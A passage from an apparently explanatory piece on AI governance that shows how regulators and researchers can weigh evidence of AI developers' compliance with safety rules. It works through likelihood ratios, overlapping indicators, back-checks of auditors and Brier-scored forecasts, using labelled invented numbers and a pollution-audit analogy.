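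Back-checks seem more practical. A regulator could ask a second evaluator to repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests, or to make unannounced checks of the original records behind a few release decisions. The second evaluator would need the same access, and the regulator would have to pay for it. But according to Cotra, companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify. So although two evaluators can compare how many days testers had with a model, they can't yet compare measurements of its danger the way chemists compare measurements of waste water.

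### Weighing several indicators

Once researchers have some idea of how often an indicator misleads, they can decide how much weight to give it. The earlier example of a published framework started from even odds. More generally,

new odds = old odds × P(sign | complier) / P(sign | non-complier)

Odds are the probability of compliance divided by the probability of non-compliance. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the sign is not evidence either way, and a ratio above 1 means it is evidence of compliance.

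Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer complies with a rule to fix serious safety problems.

| Evidence | Compliers that show it | Non-compliers that show it | Likelihood ratio | New odds | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 0.43 | 30% |
| Published framework | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 0.51 | 34% |
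| Documented fix after an outside finding | 50% | 10% | 5 | 2.54 | 72% |

The framework again adds little, while the documented fix changes the observer's estimate considerably. If the developer had a framework but no documented fix, the second ratio would be 0.50 / 0.90, or 0.56, and the probability would fall to about 22%.

The answer still depends on the starting point. The same two signs bring someone who starts at 10% to about 40%, and someone who starts at 50% to about 86%. Researchers should therefore publish their ratios separately, so that readers with a different starting point can do their own calculation. The Belfer study's count of documented fixes can't supply these ratios, because the study did not independently establish which developers complied.

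The Gujarat data give rough likelihood ratios for an auditor's passing report. If auditors passed every reading that really was within the limit, they also passed about 65% of readings that exceeded it under the old system and about 14% under the new one. The ratios are then about 1.5 (1 / 0.65) and 7. If the probability of compliance was 30% before the report, a passing report would raise it to about 40% under the old system and 75% under the new one. These ratios are upper limits, because auditors may have failed some compliant readings.

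Gaming would also make documented fixes weaker evidence of compliance. If superficial announcements raised the share of non-compliers with a documented fix from 10% to 30%, the likelihood ratio would drop from 5 to 1.7, and the final probability in the example would drop from 72% to 46%.

### Indicators that share evidence

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if knowing one sign does not help predict the other, both among compliers and among non-compliers. Many AI indicators fail this test because they come from the same documents.

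Suppose the developer also gets a high grade on a scorecard, and that among all developers, 60% of compliers and 20% of non-compliers get one. The grade adds little new evidence, because the graders read the same framework and gave credit for the same documented fix. If the grade were independent evidence, it would triple the odds of compliance, raising the probability from 72% to 88%.

Comparing only developers that already have both signs avoids counting the fix twice, as the naive calculation did. If 90% of those that comply and 85% of those that don't get a high grade, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06, and the probability of compliance rises to about 73%.

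Indicators reinforce each other only if they have different sources of error. A developer's announcement that it fixed a problem is better supported by an outside team's failed attempt to reproduce the problem than by a scorecard that quotes the announcement. The announcement and the outside test may still share an error, because the company could patch only the example that outsiders were going to test. Observers who can't estimate this overlap should calculate the combined strength of the evidence twice, once treating the indicators as independent and once using only the strongest one, and report the range.

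### Forecasts recorded in advance

Nobody yet has reliable ratios for AI developers, but forecasts recorded in advance could test provisional ones. In 2027, for example, researchers could estimate the probability that each developer's first Illinois audit will find that the developer kept a particular promise in its framework, and publish that estimate with the indicators and ratios behind it.

The Brier score is a simple way to grade such forecasts. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose ten cases show both signs from the example. One forecaster gives each a 72% chance of compliance, and another ignores the signs and says 30% every time. If seven are compliant, the first scores 0.21 and the second 0.37. If only three are, the first scores about 0.39 and the second 0.21, and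 the first forecaster should reconsider the ratios.

Estimating a likelihood ratio precisely would take many cases. Suppose researchers establish the conduct of 20 companies and find a documented fix at five of ten compliers and one of ten non-compliers. The estimated ratio is 5, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 35, so the fix might be strong evidence of compliance or none at all. Researchers could add cases by forecasting separate promises instead of whole companies, but promises by the same developer are not independent of each other, and neither are its model releases.

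The audit results used to grade the forecasts also need checking. If Illinois's auditors passed nearly everyone, as Gujarat's did under the old system, forecasters would score best by predicting that everyone would pass. Some of the audits would therefore need back-checks.
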